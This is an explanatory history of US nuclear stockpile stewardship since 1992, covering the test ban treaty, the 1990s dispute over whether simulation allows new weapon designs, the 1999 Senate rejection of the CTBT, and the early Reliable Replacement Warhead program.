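# Stockpile stewardship and the design of new nuclear weapons without testing

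## Nuclear tests, the test ban and the program that replaced tests

Stockpile stewardship is the upkeep of nuclear weapons without test explosions. The United States has relied on it since its last nuclear test, in September 1992. Three laboratories do the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia engineers the electronics and other parts around it. Since 2000 all three have reported to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Through the Stockpile Stewardship Program, they use computer simulation, laboratory experiments and the records of old tests in place of explosions, and every year they assess whether each type of weapon remains safe and reliable.

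The program has had two sets of critics since the 1990s. Some supporters of a test ban fear that tools good enough to show that old weapons still work are also good enough to design new ones, which would defeat much of the ban's purpose. Opponents of the ban doubt that the tools can even show that old weapons still work. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the issue repeatedly in the 1990s, and artificial intelligence has revived the debate since 2025. Both criticisms depend on what test explosions provided that calculation could not.

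### What the tests were for

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The more familiar figure of 1,030 leaves out 24 joint tests with Britain. Some tests set off several devices at once, so the department lists a purpose for each of the 1,149 detonations. It classes 890 of them (77 percent) as weapons related, meaning that they mainly gathered data on nuclear devices. Another 100 measured the effects of explosions on military systems, and 88 were safety experiments. The rest were for joint work with Britain, plans to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering, and research on detecting other countries' tests.

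"Weapons related" tests included both work on new designs and checks on existing weapons. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002), most tests served the development of new designs, and only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to warheads that entered the stockpile. Checks on stockpiled types became routine only in the last decade of testing, when they made up about one of the roughly 13 tests held each year. All but two of these checks used newly made weapons, so they confirmed that the factory had built the design correctly but revealed almost nothing about the effects of aging. The laboratories relied on taking weapons apart to study aging, and no one ever identified a need to explode old weapons at regular intervals.

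A new design, by contrast, took several explosions. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, by the physicist Richard Garwin (1997), gives figures of about six tests per new model for the United States and 22 for France. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021) gives a rougher American figure, "of order ten". Both American figures are too small for a statistical sample, and the National Academies point out that the tests were not meant to provide one. The tests were valuable because they showed designers where their predictions were wrong.

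Predictions of a weapon's yield could be very wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, an experimental thermonuclear device, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners had estimated a yield of six megatons, but it produced fifteen, two and a half times as much, as the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) recounts. Fallout forced the evacuation of more than 230 people and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bravo remains the largest American test. The designers had allowed for a yield that high, contrary to the legend that it surprised everyone. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) cite a message sent eleven days before the shot in which the Los Alamos designers gave a separately calculated upper limit for safety planning, which was high enough to include fifteen megatons.

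Bravo was an early experiment, from a time when computers were weak, so later faults in weapons already in service are more relevant to the present problem. Frankel and colleagues describe a 1987 Livermore report that listed fourteen designs, later fifteen, with faults that were found after deployment and led to further nuclear tests. Nine of them dated from the rush before and during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. In that period, weapon builders changed the chemical explosive in one warhead, the W52, and put it into the stockpile without a test. The National Academies found this record reassuring for a test ban. They concluded that in almost every case, either the repair had not really required a nuclear test or the original development had included too few. All the failures also appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into service, which suggests that new or hastily altered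 designs are a much greater risk than aging. But Frankel and colleagues also record a worry that weakens this reassurance, that decades of repairs could gradually make a weapon different from the version the laboratories tested.

### How testing stopped

The Soviet Union stopped testing first, under a moratorium that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in October 1991. Members of Congress from both parties responded with an amendment to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. The amendment suspended American testing for nine months, then allowed at most 15 more tests to address specific safety or reliability problems. Testing had to end after 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then.

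The United States carried out none of the 15 tests. Frank von Hippel, who took part in the debate and opposed testing, describes the decision in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). In the spring of 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, had to decide whether to approve all 15. She called a meeting at which the laboratories presented their case and outside experts, including von Hippel, questioned it. The laboratories did not appear to have specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon, and O'Leary was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of Sandia then told her, in effect, that the laboratories could accept an end to testing if they received as much money as before. Clinton sided with O'Leary in July and extended the moratorium. His staff later made the budget office provide at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons program.

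Congress established the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. In the 1990s officials usually called it Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship. On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a test ban that permitted no nuclear yield, and said that the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent under such a treaty. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) the following year, and the United States was the first to sign it, on 24 September 1996. According to an anniversary brochure from the U.S. Department of Energy (2015), the package that the administration sent to the Senate included an understanding that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent.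 The Senate refused its consent in 1999, and the treaty is not in force.

### What the treaty forbids

The preamble of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) states that an end to nuclear explosions will serve disarmament "by constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and by ending work on advanced new types. Critics of stewardship have cited this sentence ever since. The operative rule, in Article I, is much narrower. It forbids each party to set off a nuclear explosion, whether as a weapon test or for any other purpose, but does not prohibit calculations, drawings or laboratory experiments.

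The Clinton administration's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty treats the preamble's language as a statement of what a halt to explosions will bring about. Garwin likewise called the treaty a ban on explosions and said it did not commit nuclear-armed states even to stop developing weapons. A laboratory that designs a new warhead but never explodes it therefore does not violate Article I. Whether it defeats the purpose stated in the preamble depends on how good the design can be without a test.

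The drafters also left "nuclear explosion" undefined, and the United States decided that a formal definition would cause more problems than it solved. In practice, the United States prohibits tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, the laboratories may compress plutonium with chemical explosives in Nevada as long as the material stays subcritical, meaning that it never reaches that point. They may not conduct hydronuclear tests, which release a very small nuclear yield, typically less than the energy of the chemical explosive. The chief American negotiator testified in 1999 that Russia had understood the ban in the same strict sense, but Frankel and colleagues say the Russian definition permits tests of very low yield.

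### Working without tests

Simulation is the first of the stewardship program's three sources of knowledge. Scientists divided how a weapon works into a sequence of steps, studied each one, and combined them in large computer programs that calculate the whole explosion. In the 1990s the laboratories estimated that this would take about 10,000 times the power of the best computers then available, and the Energy Department set up a program with the computer industry to reach that level in ten years.

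Laboratory experiments are the second source. An X-ray machine at Los Alamos photographs full-scale mock implosions that use a substitute for plutonium, while subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium in smaller arrangements. At Livermore, the 192 lasers of the National Ignition Facility produce extreme heat and pressure in a tiny target. In a brochure promoting its own work, the U.S. Department of Energy maintains that all this has taught scientists more about weapons than explosions could have. The claim is plausible for the separate steps of a detonation, because laboratory instruments can record them in finer detail than equipment at the bottom of a test shaft could. But no permitted experiment runs every step together at full size. Von Hippel notes that the Livermore lasers deliver about as much energy as half a kilogram of chemical explosive.

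Only the old explosions did that, and their records are the third source. A simulation rests on approximations, and their errors can cancel out in one design and add up in another. Agreement with each separate experiment therefore does not prove that the calculation of the whole is right. The laboratories have to run the program on a device they once exploded and compare the results with the measurements. If it reproduces many such tests, they have reason to trust it for designs that lie among them. These designs form the tested range, meaning those close enough to past test explosions for the test data to check a simulation of them. The program also produces results for designs outside that range, but there are no measurements to check them against.

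Weapon designers already relied on calculation before US nuclear testing ended in 1992. The National Academies point out that developers could never explode a weapon under all the conditions in the military's specifications, so they filled the gaps with computer models, often primitive ones. When testing ended, designers lost the means to find out when a model was wrong.

The program's final product is certification, the laboratories' formal judgment that a weapon will perform as the military requires. Frankel and colleagues see a conflict of interest in this arrangement and recommend a standing independent body to review it. The program's planners expected no new weapons, but from the beginning they also required the laboratories to keep the ability to design them. The government therefore openly set out to preserve the capability that critics are suspicious about.

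### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories compare two quantities to judge, without a test explosion, whether a weapon will work. The margin is how far the expected performance exceeds the minimum needed, and the uncertainty is how wrong that expectation could be. If the margin divided by the uncertainty is above one, the weapon should work even when the estimate is as wrong as the laboratories think it could be.

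An example with invented numbers shows why a simulation can be adequate for one design and inadequate for another. Suppose that a weapon must score at least 100 and that the computer predicts 120 for each of two designs, giving both a margin of 20. The first design closely resembles devices from past tests, and comparison with those tests shows that the prediction could be off by 10. The ratio of margin to possible error is therefore 2, and the worst expected score is 110. The second design lies outside the tested range, so its makers must allow for an error of 40. Its ratio is only 0.5, and it could score as low as 80 and fail, so only the first design merits certification.

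The second design's makers could try to fix it by giving it a larger margin. A predicted score above 140 would raise the ratio above one, provided that 40 really is the largest likely error. But that uncertainty is also an estimate, and there is little to check it against outside the tested range. Bravo's designers set their upper limit high enough, but nothing guarantees that the designers of an untested weapon would do the same.

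### Four meanings of "new design"

People on both sides of the dispute speak of "new" weapons and often mean different things. Four meanings need to be kept apart.

1. A rebuilt old weapon. Workers replace aged parts with fresh ones made to the original design or very close to it. Small differences creep in, and the National Academies concede that their effects are not reliably calculable, but expect them to be small because the weapons in the stockpile tolerate slight variation.

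2. An unchanged nuclear explosive package with a new use. The package goes into a different bomb casing or missile, or gets new electronics. Most of a warhead's roughly 6,000 components lie outside the package, and engineers may test those freely under the treaty. A package that the laboratories once tested but never deployed belongs here as well. In 2002 the National Academies thought that the main obstacle to fielding more weapons of this kind was a shortage of factory capacity for their plutonium cores.

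3. A changed package within the tested range. Designers alter the nuclear part itself but stay near devices whose test records they hold. Garwin thought that a state could build such a weapon without ever having full confidence in it.

4. A concept outside the tested range. The usual example is the X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which the United States pursued in the 1980s as a missile defense.

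Whether a changed nuclear explosive package still falls within the range of tested designs is a matter of judgment, because old test data become less relevant gradually as a design moves away from them. The National Academies did not try to define the boundary. They accepted that a test ban would prevent the United States from certifying new designs with as much confidence as it has in its existing weapons, and regarded this as a real constraint on American freedom of action. A warhead can still be new to the military, with a new name, missile and target, while its nuclear explosive package is decades old.

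## The 1990s dispute over whether simulation would produce new weapons

In 1994 the Energy Department asked JASON to evaluate its plan for managing without nuclear tests. Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) endorsed the plan that November in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*. They called a strong stewardship program essential to confidence in American weapons under a test ban and backed most of the proposed new facilities, including the giant laser at Livermore.

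Drell and colleagues worried mainly about diplomacy. They found it "worrisome" that other governments might see stewardship as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". They thought this view most likely in countries without much advanced technology, which would not appreciate how much a lack of testing limits designers. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries had renounced nuclear weapons, and the recognized nuclear powers had promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty's members were to decide in 1995 whether to make it permanent, and the United States wanted them to do so. Drell and colleagues asked the U.S. government to run the program with restraint and openness, declassify as much of it as possible and bring in foreign scientists.

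Suspicious readers could find support in the same review. JASON expected the stockpile to keep basically the same designs for perhaps a decade or more, because President Bush had ruled out new ones in 1992. But it assumed that the United States would "retain a capability to design and build new weapons", which it could deploy if the need arose, and that this could lead to renewed testing. Very few people had the necessary skills. Livermore had 29 designers of nuclear explosive packages, down from 50 five years earlier, and Los Alamos had 26.

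Drell and colleagues did not treat the limits of simulation as permanent either. They wrote that most experts would agree that "today" the laboratories could not introduce design changes, even to improve safety, without a proof test. With much more computation, the laboratories might develop a "limited capability for redesign of warheads without proof-testing". Better X-ray pictures of mock implosions might also eventually make the laboratories willing to attempt relatively simple changes. Such changes fit one of the four meanings of "new design", a changed package within the tested range, and JASON described no route to a concept outside that range.

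Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, objected that JASON was not independent. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) pointed out that Sidney Drell, who chaired the review, worked at a Stanford accelerator that received about $180 million a year from the Energy Department. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and his complaint about the questions JASON received is stronger. The department had asked how much each part of the plan would contribute to science, the laboratories' skills and confidence in the weapons, but not which parts were necessary, whether they were worth their cost, or whether a simpler approach would do. When an arms control campaigner asked Drell what evidence he had about foreign reactions to the Livermore laser, Drell said the group had relied on its own judgment.

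Mello overstated JASON's position when he wrote that it assumed new weapons must be developed and deployed. JASON had assumed only that the country would keep the ability to do so. But Mello was right that the Pentagon wanted that ability. At a briefing in September 1994, defense officials listed a "capability to design, fabricate, and certify new warheads" among their requirements for the Energy Department. The laboratories would have to certify any such warheads without testing them, since testing was no longer allowed.

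### The finding about past faults

JASON returned to the subject in August 1995 with a panel of 14 that included former weapon designers. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. This conclusion relied on the test record, including about 150 tests of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. Eight days later, Clinton announced that he would seek a complete test ban.

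The panel listed as a key assumption that the country would continue not to develop new designs, so its confidence extended only to existing weapons and faithful rebuilds of them. It warned the laboratories to resist making "improvements", which might make a weapon less reliable.

Drell and colleagues also found that the faults that had once needed nuclear tests to resolve came mainly from "incomplete or inadequate design activities". Like the National Academies' later finding that failures appeared soon after a weapon entered service, this counts against trusting new designs, because each one may contain new mistakes that no explosion will expose under a test ban. The panel acknowledged that the old mistakes came partly from limited knowledge and weak computers. Modern designers would probably make fewer, but a simulation cannot reveal an effect that its programmers left out.

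### What the critics found in government documents

Officials insisted that they were not working on new weapons. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile stewardship program strategy* (1994), the weapons program was shifting from improving military performance to maintaining the existing stockpile. The strategy states, "No new weapons are being designed," a sentence that Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) quote in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?*, a recent revival of the critique. Critics in the 1990s responded mainly by citing the government's own documents.

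In *The Nuclear Safety Smokescreen*, written for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a Maryland group that gave technical support to local campaigners, Zerriffi and Makhijani (1996) argued that safety could not explain the program. In the department's own records, aging accounted for only 12 percent of the types of safety problem, and for none of those in the component that starts the nuclear explosion. The two concluded that the new facilities had more to do with very high reliability and the ability to design warheads than with safety.

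They had some evidence about intentions. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, testified in March 1996 that the engineers who would one day replace the stockpile were probably just entering kindergarten. He said they would "have to design whole systems with real deliverables" to learn the craft. A draft plan for the department's supercomputer program promised "virtual testing and prototyping capabilities", although a note on its web page said the contents were not official policy.

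Zerriffi and Makhijani thought it unlikely that the laboratories could bring radically new warheads into production without testing. But they thought designers could do most of the work on a new weapon, hold it ready, and finish quickly if the United States left the treaty. They compared this with the Boeing 777, which Boeing designed largely with computers and wind tunnels. The comparison supports only this limited claim, since Boeing still flew test aircraft before delivering any to airlines. They feared that a generation of designers who had never seen their work tested would have every incentive to press for an end to the ban.

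In 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, and other groups sued Energy Secretary Federico Peña. They argued that the department's environmental review had considered only one way to carry out stewardship, and asked the judge to halt parts of the program until the department redid the review. Mello (1997), in a declaration supporting the suit, calculated that a full year's halt would affect at most 18 percent of the program's budget, including money for the new supercomputers and for the Livermore laser, which the department went on to build. He cited the 1995 JASON review as evidence and called its members "a very prestigious group", two years after he had questioned JASON's independence.

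### A bomb, two warheads and a proposed line

NRDC made the most detailed case against the program. In two reports, *End Run* (August 1997) and *Explosive Alliances* (January 1998), it analyzed the department's strategy of certifying weapons by calculation. In the second, Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie argued that the more likely purpose of three-dimensional simulation was "to implement future changes in nuclear explosive packages of stockpile weapons". Mello, Lichterman and Weida quoted that passage in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999) and added that the laboratories were doing 1,400 times as much weapons calculation in 1999 as in 1992, when they were still designing and testing weapons.

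The Natural Resources Defense Council's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), a paper for a conference in Como, Italy, gives more specific examples. It draws on a censored copy of the department's 1997 stewardship plan and on 41 documents that NRDC obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In the plan, officials listed the capability to "design and develop new nuclear weapons" among the program's needs.

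One example was the B61-11 bomb. Engineers modified an existing bomb to burrow into the ground before exploding, so that it could destroy deeply buried targets. They left the nuclear explosive package unchanged, so the test ban had no bearing on whether it would explode. The B61-11 was to replace the B53, an older and much more powerful bomb that lacked modern safety features, but it also gave the United States what NRDC called a new military capability. In April 1996, as Zerriffi and Makhijani recount, defense officials suggested using it against a suspected chemical weapons factory in Libya, and the Pentagon then denied any such plan.

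In April 1995 the Navy asked the Energy Department to help it prepare alternatives to the two types of warhead then in service on Trident submarine missiles. Livermore and Sandia worked on a design that would reuse the plutonium core of an existing weapon in an altered package. Los Alamos worked on a package with a newly designed core. Its designers wanted one they could certify without a nuclear test, so they reviewed old test data for robust designs with large margins. The Navy had not ordered either warhead, but the planners meant to take the designs far enough for engineers to complete development within three years of a decision to go ahead.

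The Energy Department had its own reasons to take part. In a briefing slide, an official called the study an "opportunity to realistically apply science-based stockpile stewardship concepts" and said the requirement was to preserve design skills. According to the minutes of a December 1995 meeting, everyone involved saw the study as a "forcing function", a way to make the department define how it would certify a new weapon and then try out the method.

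The planners first met on 29 June 1995, five weeks before JASON published its assumption that the country would develop no new designs. Officials could say that a study without a production order did not break that policy. But NRDC classed the work as the third of the government's seven traditional stages in a warhead's life, when development begins. It also conceded that neither design seemed very different from tested weapons. Both were modified packages within the tested range, for much the same job as the warheads they might replace.

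NRDC's evidence for work on concepts outside the tested range was indirect. In 1995 Livermore scientists proposed 200 laser shots over three years on X-ray lasers and related physics, partly to preserve their "core competency in advanced nuclear design". They also wanted X-ray lasers as measuring instruments and for uses outside the weapons program. Such experiments could maintain some of the knowledge behind the X-ray laser weapon of the 1980s but could not show that the weapon would work. The United States had failed to develop it even when it was free to test.

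NRDC proposed that work on a weapon should be considered contrary to the intent of a test ban if it changed the nuclear explosive package. The proposal has a sound technical basis, because the package is the one part of a weapon that engineers cannot fully test under the treaty. As a rule about new weapons, though, it gives odd results in some cases. It permits the B61-11, even though NRDC criticized that weapon for its new capability. Yet it counts against structural repairs then planned for the W87, a missile warhead, because they affected the package, even though they were meant to extend the weapon's life.

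The 1997 plan also weakens the more alarming readings of NRDC's case. In a passage that NRDC quotes, the department's planners concede that experiments without a nuclear yield "do not adequately address" a key phase of the explosion, and that a failure in that phase would be catastrophic for the warhead's performance. The planners wanted to be able to certify new designs without testing, but they did not yet have the means. NRDC itself described certifying an entirely new weapon as a "future threshold".

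### The replies

The Clinton administration denied that it intended to get around the ban. The Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* quotes Robert Bell, the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff. In July 1996, near the end of the treaty negotiations, Bell said that the United States was not looking for technological ways to build new types of weapon without tests. He accepted that the treaty would "rule out opportunities to create new weapon types, absent nuclear testing". The Energy Department also said that stewardship would lead to minor modifications, not new warhead designs.

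Bell's statement excludes the X-ray laser but allows for the B61-11. Whether it covers the Trident study depends on what he meant by a "type", since a newly designed package for an old mission might or might not count as one. The Energy Department's denial is harder to reconcile with the work at Los Alamos, unless a design counts as new only once someone decides to produce it.

Richard Garwin, who had served on the 1995 JASON panel, gave a more technical answer in his 1997 article for the Arms Control Association. He argued that a country could build new weapons within its existing experience, though it could never fully trust them, and that the treaty would prevent radically new ones. He also thought the United States was very unlikely to replace weapons in which it had high confidence with designs in which it had less. This argument is persuasive for a replacement that does the same job,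 like the Trident warheads. It is weaker when no existing weapon can do the job, because a government might then settle for lower confidence. Even then, the B61-11 suggests that officials would first look for a tested package to adapt.

Garwin also attributed the demand for supercomputers mostly to the study of flaws in old weapons rather than to the design of new ones. An intact weapon is symmetrical, which makes the calculation much simpler. A crack or a patch of corrosion breaks the symmetry and requires a full three-dimensional calculation, which takes vastly more computing power. Garwin saw no great benefit in designing weapons that lacked symmetry. Mello, Lichterman and Weida thought it pointless to study the flaws, because workers could simply replace a cracked part. They pointed out that designers had created every weapon in the stockpile on computers no better than one that cost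 $10,000 in 1999. That is a fair argument against buying supercomputers for maintenance. It also suggests that computing power had never been the main obstacle to a new weapon, and that designers trusted their work because nuclear tests had shown that it worked.

Garwin agreed with the critics on several points. He wrote that a large part of the program preserved the ability to design and test new weapons in case the treaty collapsed. He also thought it riskier to change materials or manufacturing processes and justify the change by computation than to copy the original parts. Mello and his co-authors predicted that untestable innovations would reduce confidence in the stockpile and help those who wanted to resume testing. Both sides therefore accepted that untested changes to a nuclear explosive package reduce confidence, a premise that opponents of the treaty soon used to argue against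 the ban. They disagreed about whether laboratories with new tools and young designers to train would refrain from changing the package.

### How the program looked abroad

JASON had expected suspicion mainly from countries that did not understand the technology. A survey of negotiating positions by Jonathan Medalia of the Congressional Research Service, which Mello quotes, suggests that countries with technical expertise, such as Germany and Sweden, were also suspicious. Indonesia wanted the treaty to ban computer simulation of nuclear tests. Egypt, Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for testing, and Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan wanted the test sites closed. Medalia reported that many countries without nuclear weapons hoped the treaty would take away the nuclear powers' ability to design and certify new ones, but the final text bans only explosions.

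India objected most strongly. It had long campaigned for a test ban and, as Zerriffi and Makhijani explain, wanted one that would stop the nuclear powers from improving their arsenals as well as stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament, which was negotiating the treaty in Geneva, that India could not accept "any restraints on its capability" while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their nuclear weapons. Prager and Córdova Carrizales use her statement to argue that stewardship unsettles states that have no such program, but the words they quote are about disarmament and do not mention simulation. India also had its own option to build nuclear weapons to protect, having exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

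Mello, Lichterman and Weida report that India cited the American program as one justification for its May 1998 nuclear tests. A government defending its tests has an interest in pointing to what others are doing, so this is weak evidence that stewardship caused them. But it does show that the program could serve as a public excuse for testing. This is similar to JASON's fear in 1994 that the program might hinder nonproliferation.

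## The 1999 Senate vote and the warheads proposed since

President Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997. Approval required a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if every senator voted, and Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats. The treaty's opponents argued that simulation was too weak even for the existing weapons, the reverse of the disarmament groups' complaint.

### The 1997 hearing

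Five weeks later a subcommittee under Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, held a hearing on the question. The published record, the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), contains testimony from three witnesses and letters from two laboratory directors. Cochran opened by quoting remarks that senior laboratory and Energy Department officials had made to his staff, including "We do not know if stockpile stewardship is good enough". He said nearly all of these officials would have preferred to join the treaty later, when the program was more mature.

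Victor Reis, who ran the program at the Energy Department, was much more confident. Asked whether it could maintain the weapons without tests for 10, 20 or 30 years, he gave an almost "unqualified yes". He told Senator Carl Levin that he said "almost" mainly because he doubted that future Congresses would keep paying for the program. But Reis was speaking only of existing weapons. In an exchange about safety, he said that with a new type of stockpile "all bets are off". One of his examples of success was the B61-11, the earth-penetrating bomb that NRDC had criticized.

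James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, accepted that the weapons were sound at the time but worried about "the decades ahead". Suppliers close and materials change, so replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals. The engineers with test experience would also retire. Schlesinger asked the senators to imagine the country after 36 years without a test, depending on people who had never designed or tested a weapon. By 2026 it had gone 34 years without one. He would have been more comfortable with a treaty that expired after a set time and allowed very small tests. He also reported that some foreign governments found stewardship "too credible" because they suspected the Americans of using superior technology to maintain their own weapons while everyone else's decayed.

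The third witness, Robert Barker, was a former Livermore weapon designer who spoke only for himself. He wanted testing to resume, ideally with at least six tests a year. From 1986 to 1992 he had advised the defense secretary on nuclear weapons, and about once a year the Energy Department had told him that a whole class of weapons might be unsafe or not work. The day before each warning, he said, the same experts would have assured him that all was well. Barker borrowed a comparison from John Nuckolls, a former Livermore director, who said that an arsenal can tolerate a few "lemons" but that a design fault is like a recall of every car of one model.

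Barker's experience is a good reason not to rely too much on an annual certificate. It is weaker evidence that the country needed nuclear tests, because by his own account they had been critical to finding or fixing only some of these faults. When Barker said that regular tests would give higher confidence, Levin answered that probably no one disagreed, and that the issue was whether confidence without them was adequate. No one at the hearing could say how much confidence was adequate, and Barker complained that nobody had decided this or even settled who should decide it.

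### What the laboratories would certify

Before the hearing, Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, had sent 21 questions to the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos. Both replied that they had certified their weapons without a test. Bruce Tarter of Livermore remained confident in the stockpile. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos wrote that confidence had "decreased somewhat" since 1992 but that the decline was manageable. His laboratory had found several problems that it would once have settled with a nuclear test, and had resolved them with calculations, laboratory experiments, old test data and a review by Livermore. Hecker warned against replacing a strong scientific program with an occasional explosion, which would mainly reveal existing problems rather than help predict new ones.

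Kyl asked whether the directors would certify a new design without testing it. Tarter said it depended on how new the design was. He did not consider a repackaged or slightly modified design really new, and thought it would probably need no test if the stewardship program met its goals. A design further from existing ones, but similar in concept, might need low-yield tests, and a major departure would need several larger tests, he said. He thus divided one of the four meanings of "new design", a changed package within the tested range, into designs he might certify by calculation and designs that might need tests.

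Hecker would not certify a new warhead that was as powerful for its weight as those in the stockpile. But he thought it might be possible to certify a "very robust" one with large margins in weight and volume. Seven years later, Congress began to fund a warhead based on much the same principle.

### The vote of October 1999

The treaty made little progress for two years. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it, and Democrats demanded hearings and a vote. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leaders suddenly offered a vote, and the Democrats accepted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the agreement allowed up to ten hours of general debate, beginning on 8 October, with a vote on the 12th or 13th. The treaty soon proved to be far short of the votes it needed, and many senators on both sides wanted to delay the vote. But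 the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, and several senators refused to change it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) devoted its hearing on 7 October to whether stewardship could adequately verify that the weapons were safe and reliable. International Information Programs, the government's news service, reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told the senators the country had spent $28 billion on the program since 1992 and that it was "working now". Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, gave the program an "excellent chance" of maintaining the weapons without tests but said it was "not a sure thing". The first extensions of weapons' service lives had needed more work than expected, major facilities were behind schedule, and the program had received less money each year than it requested. He called the program a race to build the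 new tools before the designers with test experience left. Browne (1999), Hecker's successor at Los Alamos, said in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* that no one could take the weapons' safety and reliability for granted.

Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, had the most doubts. The directors had often called stewardship the best way they knew to maintain the weapons without testing. Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, pointed out that this was nearly a tautology, because the government had told them to consider only methods that excluded testing. He could not guarantee that the program would succeed, or even that anyone could prove that it had. He said confidence would eventually decline, though no one could predict how fast.

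Yet Robinson also said that the treaty would not freeze the American arsenal. The laboratories could not create completely new concepts without testing, he said, but "many previously tested designs could be weaponized to provide new military capabilities". His example was a low-yield weapon. If an enemy used chemical or biological weapons in a regional war, a threat to respond with the large weapons then in service might not be believable. He thought the country could deploy proven designs of lower yield without tests.

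Opponents outside the laboratories emphasized the doubts more. On the day of the hearing, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* by Spring (1999). According to the Congressional Record, one opponent said in the debate that the hearings confirmed a New York Times headline, "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety".

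On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Four Republicans supported it, and no Democrat voted against it.

The treaty had problems besides its reliance on simulation, so the vote count does not measure how many senators distrusted simulation. Robinson testified that no one could verify a ban that covered nuclear explosions of every size, and Tarter had told Kyl that the planned monitoring network would be less reliable for explosions below about one kiloton. A senator could therefore trust the American laboratories and still fear undetected Russian tests. Supporters relied heavily on the hope that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which was central to Defense Secretary William Cohen's testimony as International Information Programs reported it. The near party-line vote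 and the hurried schedule suggest that many senators were also voting with their leaders. Still, the National Research Council's 2012 review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, calls doubt that the laboratories could maintain the arsenal without tests "an important factor" in the result.

### Too weak and too strong

Treaty opponents complained that simulation was too weak, and NRDC complained that it was too strong. These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides were usually talking about different weapons.

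Barker and NRDC agreed that the lack of testing limited work on concepts outside the tested range. Barker told the Senate that there seemed to be general agreement that producing new designs without tests was an unacceptable risk. NRDC also regarded certification of an entirely new weapon as something for the future. They disagreed about whether this limit was desirable. Barker thought the country would need new weapons for new threats and counted the limit among the treaty's disadvantages, while NRDC considered it one of the treaty's main purposes.

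Disarmament groups and Robinson, the laboratory director most skeptical of the treaty, also agreed that the United States could give a weapon a new use without changing its nuclear package or conducting a nuclear test. NRDC complained about the B61-11, and Robinson cited the same bomb as proof that a test ban would not stop the United States from adapting its weapons.

The conflict is over changed packages within the tested range, such as the warheads NRDC had found under study for Trident missiles. If small differences in replacement parts can make a rebuilt weapon untrustworthy, as Barker feared, deliberate changes should be riskier still. If both must meet the same standard, simulation that is too weak for rebuilt weapons is also too weak for changed designs. But the standards may differ, because Barker wanted as much confidence as testing had provided, while NRDC needed to show only that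 a government might deploy a weapon with less. A changed design might also start with a larger margin than the old one, which could make up for greater uncertainty. The next major warhead program tried this approach.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In 2002 the National Academies concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under the treaty if the government provided enough money and spent it on that task. Their advice included closer inspection of the weapons, larger performance margins and "change discipline", which meant avoiding unnecessary alterations to the nuclear parts. They did not believe the country should add untested new designs to the stockpile.

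President George W. Bush's administration was interested in new capabilities and proposed the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which would have put an existing nuclear explosive package in a stronger case so that it could burrow deeper than the B61-11. Congress stopped funding it before it got beyond studies. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the weapons budget, did more than any other critic to stop it. He preferred a program aimed at making the arsenal easier to maintain, and in November 2004 Congress gave $9 million to the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

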